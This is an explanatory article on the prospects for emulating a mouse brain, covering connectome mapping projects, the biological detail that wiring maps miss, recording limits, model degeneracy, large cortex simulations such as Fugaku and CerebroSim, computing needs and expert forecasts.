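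The Harvard project lost federal funding for political reasons. In spring 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the project's grants, which together had provided more than $4 million the year before, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. The grants were part of more than $3.2 billion in research funding that the administration cancelled or froze at Harvard. Ila Fiete, one of the investigators, said the project was supposed to show that researchers could soon scale up to the whole mouse brain. Later that year, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the technical work seemed to be continuing without NIH support.

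On 3 September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully and ordered it to restore the money. The White House said it would appeal, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Research Funding Will Resume, Government Signals*. Federal agencies then reinstated most of the more than 900 Harvard awards they had terminated, according to a message from university officials that Joncas, Bittinger and Cahoon forwarded to medical school staff.

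"Most" does not necessarily include the connectome grants, but other records suggest that the main one survived. HigherGov's *Brain Connects*, last changed two days after the ruling, lists it as ongoing until August 2028, with $21.5 million committed. Find Trial's *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps*, a third-party listing reviewed in June 2026, still described the project as active. The smaller grant was due to end in July 2026, according to AI Analytics' *BRAIN CONNECTS*. The Allen Institute's grant also runs until August 2028 and provided $5.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year. None of these records shows how much tissue either team has imaged.

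Even if both teams succeed, they will have mapped about 4 percent of a mouse brain between them. The NIH describes BRAIN CONNECTS as a feasibility test that will help it decide whether to pay for a second five-year phase, which would map entire brains. In Britain, Wellcome made an award in 2024 to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where researchers made the original worm map. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes the laboratory's aim of mapping the complete brains of other vertebrates before moving on to the mouse.

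Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind FlyWire, now leads a $19 million effort to give more biologists access to connectome technology. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he would rather carry out many smaller projects that compare samples than find another "Mount Everest" to map. The two aims overlap, because according to Wellcome's summary, a whole-brain map would be most useful alongside many smaller maps of mouse brain tissue in which researchers have also recorded activity or labelled molecules.

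## Why would a wiring map not be enough to run a mouse brain?

Programmers have emulated an old microprocessor from little more than its wiring. This worked because its transistors all behave alike, in a way engineers understand. Neurons vary in how they behave, as do synapses, and an electron microscope shows little of this variation. Someone with a complete wiring map of a mouse brain would still have to find out what most of its parts do.

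### A chip copied from its wiring

The chip is a version of the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I computer and an early Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 removed its casing with chemicals, photographed the silicon under a light microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A program built from this wiring map computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. It is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

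In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on this copy of a microprocessor, a machine that people fully understand. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the three games still started. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 stopped none. The remaining 385 each affected only one or two games. These transistors only carry out simple steps, such as addition, but a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors".

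The other methods did not reveal how the chip works either, even with perfect data. The copy runs anyway, which fits Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that people can emulate a system without understanding it as a whole. But the programmers had to know what each part does. A transistor in this chip has three terminals and a fixed response, whereas neurons are partly random and, as Jonas and Kording put it, "vastly more complex".

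If the chip had contained two kinds of transistor that looked the same under the microscope, the team would have had to choose among 2³⁵¹⁰ possible chips, a number with more than a thousand digits. Neurons differ in far more than two ways. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) therefore argues that neuroscience needs tools to measure the properties of individual neurons before it can simulate brains as engineers simulate chips.

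### What an electron microscope leaves out

Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells and the positions and sizes of synapses. In the mouse cortex, they usually also show whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, because the two kinds look different. The images do not show most of the proteins that determine what a signal does.

Modellers can estimate the strength of a synapse from its size. In 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues measured the strength of connections between pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses with an electron microscope. A synapse's strength was roughly proportional to its size. But size does not show how reliably a synapse releases its chemical, or how its strength changes during a rapid series of spikes.

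The receiving cell's receptors determine whether a chemical excites or inhibits it. In the dark, the eye's light-sensing cells steadily release glutamate. It excites one class of the neurons they contact and inhibits another, because the two classes have different receptors. Glutamate excites most neurons in a mouse's brain, but a modeller who assumed it always does would get much of this circuit wrong.

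Ion channels determine how a neuron responds to its input. Many neurons in the thalamus, which passes signals from the senses to the cortex, can spike either steadily or in rapid bursts, but they burst only if a particular calcium channel has first recovered during a period of low voltage. A neuron's type gives only a rough idea of its channels. According to *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, how much current ion channels can carry often varies several-fold even among neurons researchers have identified as the same.

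Neuromodulators such as dopamine matter too. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. These neurons and their axons looked normal, but a few weeks after birth the mice hardly moved and stopped eating. They became active and ate within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine. A wiring map would have looked much the same before and after the injection.

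Researchers have sensors that can follow only dopamine, four other neuromodulators and seven kinds of neuropeptide in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies that found 500 to 850 peptides, or very small proteins, in the mouse brain. About half are neuropeptides in the usual sense, and the others come from proteins inside cells and may not all be signals. Orexin, one of the seven neuropeptides with sensors, is certainly important, since mice without it suddenly fall asleep. In the worm, neuropeptides explain some responses that the wiring does not predict. For most of the mouse's peptides, nobody knows how much a model would lose by leaving them out.

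The role of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is more disputed. Neuroscientists agree that glia keep neurons working, for example by clearing away used glutamate. A model could treat this support as a constant background. But some glia may also process information. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put zebrafish larvae in a virtual world where swimming no longer moved them forward. Activity in certain glia built up with each failed attempt, until the fish gave up. Artificially activating these glia also made the fish stop swimming. It is unclear how common such roles are in mice.

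A wiring map shows the brain at a single moment, so it leaves out the rules of plasticity, which govern how synapses change. The synapses may well hold the mouse's existing memories, as most neuroscientists in one survey believed, but they do not show how the mouse would form new ones.

Researchers also disagree about how precisely they would need to know all this. In 2023 the Allen Institute and its partners divided the cells of the mouse brain into about 5,300 types, according to which genes are active. If each type could be described with 100 numbers, modellers would need 530,000 numbers, compared with 7 billion if they had to describe each neuron separately. Shiu and colleagues' fly model succeeded while treating nearly all neurons alike, which suggests that describing types may be enough, though mainly for predicting whether a neuron responds rather than how strongly.

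### Recording from a living mouse

Modellers could avoid many of these measurements if they could record every neuron and adjust a model until its activity matched. But in a mouse, they can record only a small part of the brain at once. The table gives figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Method | Neurons at once | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging, head held still | Up to 1 million | 2 |
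| Calcium imaging, mouse moving freely | About 1,000 | 15–40 |
| Voltage imaging | Just over 300 | 400 |
| Electrode probes | Hundreds to a few thousand | Enough to time each spike |

(Another table in the survey gives 6 to 10 measurements a second for a million neurons, but elsewhere the survey gives that rate for the much smaller MICrONS recording.)

The million neurons make up about 1.4 percent of the mouse's 70 million, and they all lie near the surface. Cell membranes and other structures scatter light, so images get dimmer and more blurred with depth. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which scatters less, and can image neurons 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres down. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, but they are slower and heat the tissue more. According to the survey, the overall limit is about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. A mouse's brain is several millimetres deep, so most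 of it is out of reach unless surgeons remove the tissue above or insert a lens.

Two images a second are also too few to show spikes. A neuron that spikes 4 times a second, a typical average for the cortex, spikes twice between images, and one that spikes 50 times a second spikes 25 times. The microscope moves a laser from point to point, so scanning faster or recording more neurons leaves less time and light for each neuron and makes the signals noisier. Using a stronger laser to compensate would damage the tissue.

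Voltage imaging can show single spikes, but its signals are weak because the glowing molecules must sit in the cell's thin membrane. The recording of just over 300 neurons lasted about 20 minutes.

To compare recording methods, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of measurements per second of each neuron, capped at 200. The recording of a million neurons scores 2 million, and electrodes in 3,000 neurons would score 600,000. A full recording of the mouse brain would score 14 billion, 7,000 times as much as the million-neuron recording.

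Electrode probes can reach deep regions, but each detects only nearby neurons, and enough probes to cover the brain would destroy it. Researchers can instead combine results from many animals. The International Brain Laboratory, for example, inserted probes 547 times in 115 mice and sampled 267 brain areas. These data show what neurons in each area tend to do during a task, but not how the neurons of any one mouse affect each other.

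Unrecorded neurons can also cause errors in models of the recorded ones. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* analyses this problem. If an unrecorded neuron excites two recorded ones, those two will tend to spike together. A model fitted to the recording may then wrongly connect them to each other, a mistake that a wiring map could prevent.

Stimulating one neuron at a time, as researchers did in the worm, would show more directly what each neuron does. But at 30 seconds per neuron, stimulating all 70 million in a mouse brain would take about 67 years, and laboratory mice live two or three years. Researchers can speed up mapping by dividing a dead brain among many microscopes, but, as Boyden and Körding point out, they can't do this with a living one. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain is therefore likely to arrive long before a complete recording,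 if one is possible at all.

### Why a matching model can still be wrong

Even a model that matches every available recording may have the wrong settings because of what biologists call degeneracy. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* defines this as the ability of structurally different elements to produce the same output, unlike redundancy, where the elements are identical.

The best-known example is the model of the crab and lobster stomach circuit mentioned earlier. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of it. Although their settings differed, about 450,000 of these versions produced a rhythm within the range that the researchers had measured in real animals.

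Larger models behave similarly. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes 47 working models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar experiences apart. Four of them had similar activity and separated patterns about equally well, but their synaptic strengths differed greatly. In one network, an entire type of neuron never spiked.

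Degeneracy is a problem for emulation, because models that agree in one situation may disagree in another. Suppose neuron A has 10 synapses on B, B has 5 synapses on C, and each neuron multiplies its input by its own gain. When A has an activity of 1, the activity of C is

10 × (gain of B) × 5 × (gain of C)

If a recording shows that C's activity is 100, the two gains must multiply to 2. They could be 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 4 and 0.5, where the second number is C's gain. Suppose another neuron, D, has 10 synapses on C. When only D is active, again at 1, C's activity is 10 times its gain, which is 20, 10 or 5 depending on the model. All three models match the recording, but at least two of them give the wrong activity for C when only D is active.

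Real circuits can also behave alike despite such differences. In 2012, Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed the stomach circuits of crabs. The rhythms were similar from crab to crab at ordinary temperatures but broke down in different ways when the circuits became too hot.

A better test of a model is therefore to change something in the brain and see whether the model predicts the result. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* applied this test to artificial networks fitted to recordings. The test used light to alter the activity of chosen neurons. Standard networks predicted the effects poorly. Some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions, including for recordings from mice. So even partial knowledge of the wiring can rule out some wrong models.

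### When wiring and a few recordings are enough

In the example with four neurons, also recording B would determine the gains of both B and C. If B's activity is 20 when A's is 1, B's gain must be 2, so C's must be 1. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) examines when this approach works in larger networks.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used pairs of artificial networks, with a "teacher" standing in for a brain and a "student" that had the same connections but not the same single-neuron properties, such as gains. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others. Two of the teachers used real wiring, one from a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the other from a circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is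 facing.

An earlier preprint of the work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2024), reported that wiring alone was often not enough to predict neural activity. Given the wiring and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student network predicted the activity of the rest well above chance, but it failed without the wiring. The theory also indicates which neurons to record first.

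The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of separate patterns needed to describe the neurons' combined activity. If 1,000 neurons always rise and fall in step, the dimensionality is 1, and recording one neuron reveals the state of all of them. In the fly's direction circuit, one peak of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, so a few numbers describe most of the circuit's activity.

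A mouse brain might therefore not need 500 times as many recordings as a fly brain, even though it has 500 times as many neurons. But the activity of a mouse's cortex is far more complex than a peak on a ring. When Jason Manley and colleagues recorded up to a million neurons in 2024, half of the variation in activity fit into 16 dimensions related to the mouse's behaviour. The number of dimensions they could detect grew with the number of neurons recorded, without levelling off. A modest number of recordings might be enough to reproduce the broad pattern of activity in the cortex, but not its finer detail.

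The student also had an accurate map and followed the same kind of equations as its teacher. Someone modelling a mouse would have neither advantage, because real maps contain errors and nobody knows the right equations for a real neuron. The study shows that knowing the wiring greatly reduces the number of possible models, but it does not show that the remaining ones would include a correct model of a mouse.

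### Learning to predict function from structure

Researchers cannot record most of a mouse's neurons, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose using a wiring map with molecular labels to predict the neurons' behaviour. This requires rules that link structure to function. The MICrONS data from the mouse visual cortex provide some evidence that such rules exist.

In 2025 Zhuokun Ding and colleagues combined those recordings and wiring with a digital twin to work out what each neuron responds to. Excitatory neurons with similar preferences were more likely to connect, within and between layers and visual areas. The closeness of their branches did not fully explain this. Neurons that receive signals from the same cell also resembled each other more than this pairwise rule would predict.

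A modeller could use the rule in reverse and guess that a neuron responds to vertical edges if most of its known inputs come from cells that do. But the rule is only a tendency across many neurons, so it does not give the strength or timing of any one neuron's response. It also comes from studies of excitatory neurons in a few visual areas, and inhibitory neurons or other parts of the brain may follow different rules.

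Other researchers have built the MICrONS wiring into artificial networks. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, networks based on nearly 12,000 of the recorded neurons did better on decision-making tasks than networks without this wiring. That suggests the wiring is useful for computation, but doing well on a task is not evidence that a network predicts the activity of the mouse's own neurons.

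The fly vision study by Lappalainen and colleagues gives a more general reason for hope. They found that predicting activity from wiring is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to few of the others, as in real brains. Sparse wiring helps because every missing connection rules out many possible models. Even if all 3,000 synapses on an average mouse neuron came from different cells, it would receive input from only about 0.004 percent of the brain's neurons.

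Boyden and Körding want to learn the rules in small animals, first the worm and then the zebrafish larva, before applying them to the mouse. Researchers would stimulate and record a worm's neurons, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal, and repeat this with many worms. To test the resulting model, they could remove an ion channel from it and compare its behaviour with that of a worm engineered to lack the same channel.

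Some rules learned from small animals will not carry over to mice. Models of the fly brain treat glutamate as inhibitory because it usually is in flies, but it is the main excitatory neurotransmitter in the mouse brain. Most worm neurons probably do not spike, unlike most mouse neurons. Studies of small animals can show which kinds of measurement a model needs, and perhaps how to turn images of molecules into equations, but the numbers in those equations will have to come largely from mice.

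Researchers can collect some of these numbers without recording a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording neurons in living mice, then using expansion microscopy to map the receptors in the same cells. This could show how few molecular labels are enough to predict what a synapse does. If a handful is enough, a labelled map of the whole brain becomes much more practical. Current methods can label about 20 proteins in one piece of tissue, but not yet in anything near the size of a whole brain.

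### A body and senses for a mouse model

Neurons in a living mouse constantly receive signals from its body and surroundings, so an emulated brain would need a substitute for both. That substitute would have to provide more than realistic images, because mice rely heavily on smell and touch and see so poorly that they would count as legally blind by human standards. The olfactory bulb, the first brain region to process smell, contains about 7 million neurons, or a tenth of the brain's total. A model would have to calculate which receptors in the nose each smell activates and how the whiskers bend against each object.

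Each movement a mouse makes also changes what it senses next, and it sniffs and sweeps its whiskers back and forth several times a second. The brain model, the body and the virtual world must therefore exchange information many times a second.

Movement requires the spinal cord, which has about 8 million more neurons that a brain map would not include. Developers could replace it with trained controllers, as Eon did for the fly's nerve cord, with the same drawbacks. Work on virtual bodies for such models is further along. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained an artificial network to make a virtual rat move like real rats. The network's activity predicted activity in two movement-related areas of the rats' brains better than measurements of their movements did. The network did not use a rat's wiring, so it can help test ideas about movement but is not an emulation.

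The body also affects the brain through the blood. Mice that lack leptin, a hormone released by fat, eat far too much and become obese. A model that is meant to get hungry, tired or frightened would need at least rough versions of such signals.

A first model could have a much simpler body than a real mouse. Many recordings come from mice that run on a wheel and watch a screen with their heads held still. To compare a model with these mice, researchers would need to simulate the eyes, the wheel and the effects of alertness, but not a whole body or a natural environment. Such a test would reveal little about how well the model reproduces the way mice find food, avoid cats or care for their young.

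## Why do supercomputer simulations of whole cortices not count as emulations?

In 2007, researchers at IBM ran the first supercomputer simulation of a network with as many neurons as a mouse's cortex. It had 8 million neurons and about 50 billion synapses, and each second of activity took ten seconds to compute. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists the network's wiring as "completely random".

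Later simulations have more neurons, more detailed neurons or both, and their wiring is no longer completely random. But modellers still use rules to generate the individual connections, because nobody has measured them. A model built this way can have the right number of synapses and still connect most neurons to the wrong partners.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. That is roughly 2,900 synapses per neuron, close to the average for a mouse brain. Each neuron is modeled with hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project at the Allen Institute, told the technology news site GeekWire that one second of activity took at most 32 seconds to compute.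 Simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

According to the Allen Institute, the data came from its Cell Types Database and its Connectivity Atlas. The database holds the shapes and electrical responses of individual neurons. To make the atlas, researchers injected viruses that made neurons in one place glow, then followed the glowing axons through the brain. Each injection labels many neurons at once, so the atlas shows that one region sends axons to another, but not which neurons those axons contact.

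Software filled in the rest. Neulite is the program that ran the model, and Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* explains that modellers set rules for which groups of neurons connect. The software then places each synapse at random somewhere the rules allow. Neulite's *File Formats* gives an example of a synapse from neuron 0 to compartment 42 of neuron 5. It is excitatory, has a delay of 2 milliseconds, and has time constants of 0.1 milliseconds for its rise and 1.7 for its decay. After the delay, its strength is proportional to

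e^(−t/1.7) − e^(−t/0.1)

where t is the time in milliseconds. The effect peaks after 0.3 milliseconds and has fallen to 7 percent of its peak after 5. This is a reasonable description of a typical synapse, but it does not describe any particular synapse in a mouse.

The neurons are also simplified, despite having hundreds of compartments. Neulite's neuron models have their main ion channels around the cell body, and a simplified axon in place of the real one. The formula for synapses has no equivalent of NMDA receptors, which are the main reason Beniaguev and colleagues needed a deep network to match a rat neuron. The Fugaku model can show how signals weaken along a branch, but it leaves out much of what dendrites may compute.

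Neulite accepts only a constant current as input, so modellers cannot yet feed the model spikes from simulated eyes or whiskers. Arkhipov listed detailed sensory input, neuromodulators and plasticity among the missing features. The Allen Institute's announcement shows the cortex in a resting state and reports the model's size, but does not compare the model with recordings from mice.

The Allen Institute hopes that researchers will use the model to test ideas about how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages networks. But Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer without being complete or accurate. He thought Fugaku could also hold a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, but that making it realistic would take far more experimental data.

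### A human-sized network made from brain scans

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a much larger network of much simpler neurons. The network has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on 18,432 linked computers of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire models, and the synapses never change.

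The wiring is based on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which divides the brain into voxels. The model has 18,432 voxels for the cortex's 16 billion neurons, or about 870,000 neurons per voxel. Feng and colleagues set the number of neurons in a voxel in proportion to its grey matter, the tissue that contains most cell bodies. They based the connections between voxels on diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves in the brain. Water moves more easily along a bundle of axons than across it, so these scans show roughly which places the large bundles connect.

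Feng and colleagues turned the scan results into probabilities. Suppose voxel A has links with strengths of 6, 3 and 1 to voxels B, C and D. A connection that leaves A then has a 60 percent chance of ending in B, 30 percent in C and 10 percent in D.

Diffusion MRI can find thick bundles of nerve fibers and damage to them, but it does not show synapses or which way signals travel along a bundle. Two cortical voxels contain about 870,000 neurons each, so about 750 billion pairs of neurons might connect between them. The scan provides a single number for all these pairs, and the program chooses at random which ones connect.

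Random connections save memory because a computer generates random numbers with a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. Suppose a network has 16 neurons, numbered 0 to 15, and the formula multiplies a number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, then 1, then 8, so neuron 7 connects to neurons 6, 1 and 8. The program can recalculate this list whenever neuron 7 spikes, instead of storing it.

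CerebroSim does this with a much better formula, which also supplies the strength and delay of each synapse. In a test on a small part of the network, a more compact index of the connections reduced memory use to 65.0 percent of the original. Regenerating the synapses reduced it further, to 21.8 percent.

This method would not work with a measured connectome, because no known formula reproduces a real brain's connections, so a program would have to store each one. At 37 bits per synapse, Zador's figure for the human brain, listing 100 trillion connections would take about 460 terabytes, not counting the connections' strengths. The method also prevents learning, since a synapse that has changed with experience no longer matches the formula. Feng and colleagues give a different reason for leaving out plasticity. They say biologists don't know enough to set its rules across the whole brain.

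Most of the tests in *CerebroSim* measure how well the program uses the computer. For example, the program ran about 3.8 times as fast on four times as many nodes. The evidence about brain activity is two plots of spikes from 5,638 neurons, or one in every 15 million. One plot shows a healthy brain and the other an epileptic one, in which the excitatory neurons fire in more irregular clusters. Feng and colleagues do not compare either plot with recorded spikes. They acknowledge that suitable recordings are scarce and that the output of spiking simulations does not match fMRI signals well.

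Lu and colleagues' earlier human-scale model had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Its wiring also came from scans, but they tuned the model to fMRI recordings until the two had a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex.

### Blue Brain and the closeness of branches

The Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, tried to infer individual connections from the shapes of neurons. Its model of part of a rat's cortex has 4.2 million multi-compartment neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the modellers filled a virtual piece of cortex with copies of 60 types of neuron and adjusted the ion channels until each type responded as it had in laboratory recordings. They then looked for places where an axon passed close to another neuron's branches. This gave far too many possible synapses, so they removed some until the density matched measurements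 from real tissue.

Synapse density does not determine which synapses a model should keep. If an axon passes close to other neurons at 20 places but forms only five synapses, there are 15,504 ways to choose the five. A model can therefore have the right density and still connect the wrong neurons. The MICrONS data indicate that this is a problem in practice, since the closeness of branches did not fully explain which neurons connected.

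The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac made a similar criticism in 2021, calling the method a "bootstrap" that produces "realistic instantiations of possible connectomes", not a map of an actual one. But Blue Brain started long before anyone had mapped a large piece of cortex, so its modellers had to infer the wiring.

They also tested their model in more ways than the developers of CerebroSim did. To imitate the touch of a whisker, they activated the model's inputs from the thalamus, and the simulated cortex responded with timing similar to that in living animals. When they silenced chosen neurons, the model reproduced the results of experiments that had silenced neurons with light. In all, they recreated five laboratory experiments, although they had used two of these to calibrate the model.

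Some of the comparisons were indirect. The modellers tested the model with whisker stimulation, although the part of the cortex it represents does not handle the whiskers, and they used data typical of the visual cortex in other tests. They also had to replace most signals from outside the modelled region with random noise.

The modellers extended three of the five experiments beyond what the original laboratories had done. Arkhipov and colleagues intend a similar use for the mouse cortex on Fugaku. A model used this way does not have to copy one animal. If a simulated seizure spreads in the same way through many randomly wired versions of a cortex, its spread probably does not depend on particular connections. But degeneracy is still a problem, since a model can produce a realistic seizure for the wrong reason, so its predictions are best treated as ideas to test in animals.

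### The visual cortex model and its correction

Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute chose a smaller region for which they had more data. Their 2020 model of the mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 multi-compartment neurons. Another 179,000 point neurons surround these, so that the detailed neurons at the edge receive signals from all sides. A simulated thalamus turns any film into spikes, so the modellers can show the model the same images that a mouse sees.

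Billeh and colleagues adjusted the connections layer by layer until the neurons fired about as often as in electrode recordings from mice. They then gave the model moving stripes as input and compared each class of neuron with the recordings, both in its average firing rate and in how much its response depended on the stripes' angle or direction. They also tried versions with different wiring rules. The versions that fitted best led to predictions about how the real cortex is wired, and independent experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

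In 2023 Atle Rimehaug and colleagues compared the model with another measurement from mice, current source density, which is calculated from voltages at many depths in the cortex and shows where current flows into and out of cells. The model's currents did not match those in mice. The team improved the match by changing the strengths of some connections and adding feedback connections.

A model can have realistic firing rates and still have the wrong currents, because different inputs can produce the same output. Suppose one neuron receives 10 units of excitation, and another receives 30 of excitation and 20 of inhibition. Both have a net input of 10 and may spike equally often, but much more current flows in the second. The 2020 model had passed more demanding tests than most large simulations, but a new type of recording still revealed errors in its wiring.

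### How three large models score

The table compares three of the models with the criteria for a minimal brain emulation.

| Criterion | Fugaku mouse cortex | CerebroSim | Blue Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately all of the brain's neurons | No, about 13% | Yes, in number | No, about 2% |
| Connections from an accurate connectome | No | No | No |
| Diverse cell types | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| At least point neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
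| Timescale of spikes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CerebroSim scores only "partly" on cell types because it mainly distinguishes excitatory from inhibitory neurons in each layer of the cortex. If the aim were to emulate only the cortex, the Fugaku model would also meet the requirement for the number of neurons. It would still not meet the requirement for connections, which none of the three models meets.

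The fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues shows how much the connections matter. Its neurons are far simpler than those on Fugaku, but its wiring comes from a real fly. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, sugar almost never activated the motor neuron for feeding. CerebroSim uses a formula to generate its wiring randomly. If its programmers started the formula from a different number, nearly every neuron would have different partners, and the network would be just as valid. A model like this can't predict what a particular neuron does, because its neurons don't correspond to particular neurons in a brain.

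The wiring of each mouse is far from random. It reflects the types of its cells and what the animal has learned, and a random draw from regional averages loses most of this. No two mice have the same wiring, so an emulation may not need one exact set of connections, but it would still need this structure.

A better defence is that Sandberg and Bostrom's definition allows any level of detail, so these models could count as emulations of large groups of neurons. That may be the right level for studying seizures or brain waves. But the modellers would have to show that the groups in the model affect each other as they do in an animal. CerebroSim has not passed such a test, and its scans do not even show which way signals travel between groups.

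### The computer a mouse model would need

If someone had an accurate map of a mouse brain, they could simulate it with simple neuron models without a supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the requirements per neuron for models ranging from point neurons to neurons with five compartments. The table shows their figures scaled up to 70 million neurons.

| | One neuron | Whole mouse brain |
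|---|---|---|
| Computation per second | 0.3–4 million FLOP | 0.02–0.28 petaFLOP |
| Memory | 15–30 kilobytes | 1.05–2.1 terabytes |

Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the totals as about 0.1 petaFLOP (10¹⁴ FLOP) per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia AI chip, can compute this fast but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model would take four to eight of these chips, about as many as fit in a single server.

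These estimates leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia. They also assume that the chips work efficiently, and they do not include the computation needed to fit the model to recordings, which may require running the model many times.

Simulating detailed neurons takes far more computation. Feng and colleagues report that the Fugaku simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP per second. It took 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity, which required 234 petaFLOP in total, or 26 billion FLOP per neuron. This is 6,500 times the upper figure in the table. A whole mouse brain of such neurons would need about 1,800 petaFLOP per second to run in real time, slightly more than the 1,740 that the US supercomputer El Capitan can perform at full speed. The true figure would probably be lower, because most of the mouse's neurons are small granule cells that need fewer compartments.

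Brain simulations also use only a small part of a computer's speed. The Fugaku run achieved less than 2 percent of the machine's 442 petaFLOP per second. CerebroSim achieved 24.44 petaFLOP per second, about 1 percent of its nodes' theoretical peak. Moving data was a greater obstacle than arithmetic in both CerebroSim and Lu and colleagues' model.

A spike requires little calculation, but the program has to deliver it to thousands of synapses, many of them on other chips. If 70 million neurons each had 3,000 synapses and spiked four times a second, the computer would have to make 840 billion small updates every second, scattered across its memory. The messages between chips are also small. They averaged 357 bytes in CerebroSim, but a supercomputer's network typically needs packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach its full speed.

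Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by combining messages that travel in the same direction. They also used the time a real spike takes to travel along an axon. If a spike is not due at its target for several milliseconds, its message can cross the network while the processors do other work. These changes made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version using standard communication software.

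Faster processors alone will not solve the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that processing speed has roughly tripled every two years for three decades. Over the same period, the speed of moving data to and from memory grew 1.6-fold every two years, and the speed of links between chips grew 1.4-fold.

A slow simulation can still be useful for studying a seizure that lasts a few seconds, but learning takes longer. The mice that learned to control a striped pattern with their neurons improved over two weeks, which would take almost 15 months to simulate at Fugaku's speed.

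## When do experts expect a mouse brain to be emulated?

Forecasts for a digital mouse brain range from 2028 to about 2065, partly because forecasters mean different things by the term. Some mean a copy that behaves like one particular mouse, while others mean a generic model, a large simulation or only a wiring map.

### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

The broadest set of forecasts comes from a survey in *What are memories made of?* by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025). In late 2024 they emailed researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory, and people listed with an abstract at COSYNE, a computational and systems neuroscience conference. They reached 4,103 working addresses and received 312 responses, 33 from the memory researchers and 279 from the conference group. Only 230 people finished the survey.

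Participants read that a whole brain emulation is a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that nobody could tell their behaviour apart. They then gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. For the mouse, the median answers were 2045, 2065 and 2095. For the worm they were 2035, 2045 and 2055, and for the human 2075, 2125 and 2200.

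These ranges show how unsure a typical participant was, not how much participants disagreed. The dates are rough because participants chose from a list with options every ten years up to 2095, then only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". About one in ten participants thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that anyone would ever emulate a human brain.

Fewer than 8 percent of those invited responded, and they may not be typical. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to take part. But most participants came from one computational conference, and experts on how neurons compute may not be good at predicting how fast microscopes will improve.

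### Memories in a preserved brain

An emulation that behaves like a particular mouse needs that mouse's memories. Of the survey respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than of molecular details. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their memories, which is good evidence that memories do not depend on continuous activity.

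Participants agreed less about which structural details matter. A majority thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, most of which an ordinary electron microscope map does not show. Only 45.6 percent agreed that a snapshot of the whole brain, including its molecules, would in principle be enough to read out a specific memory, such as a route through a maze, while 32.1 percent disagreed.

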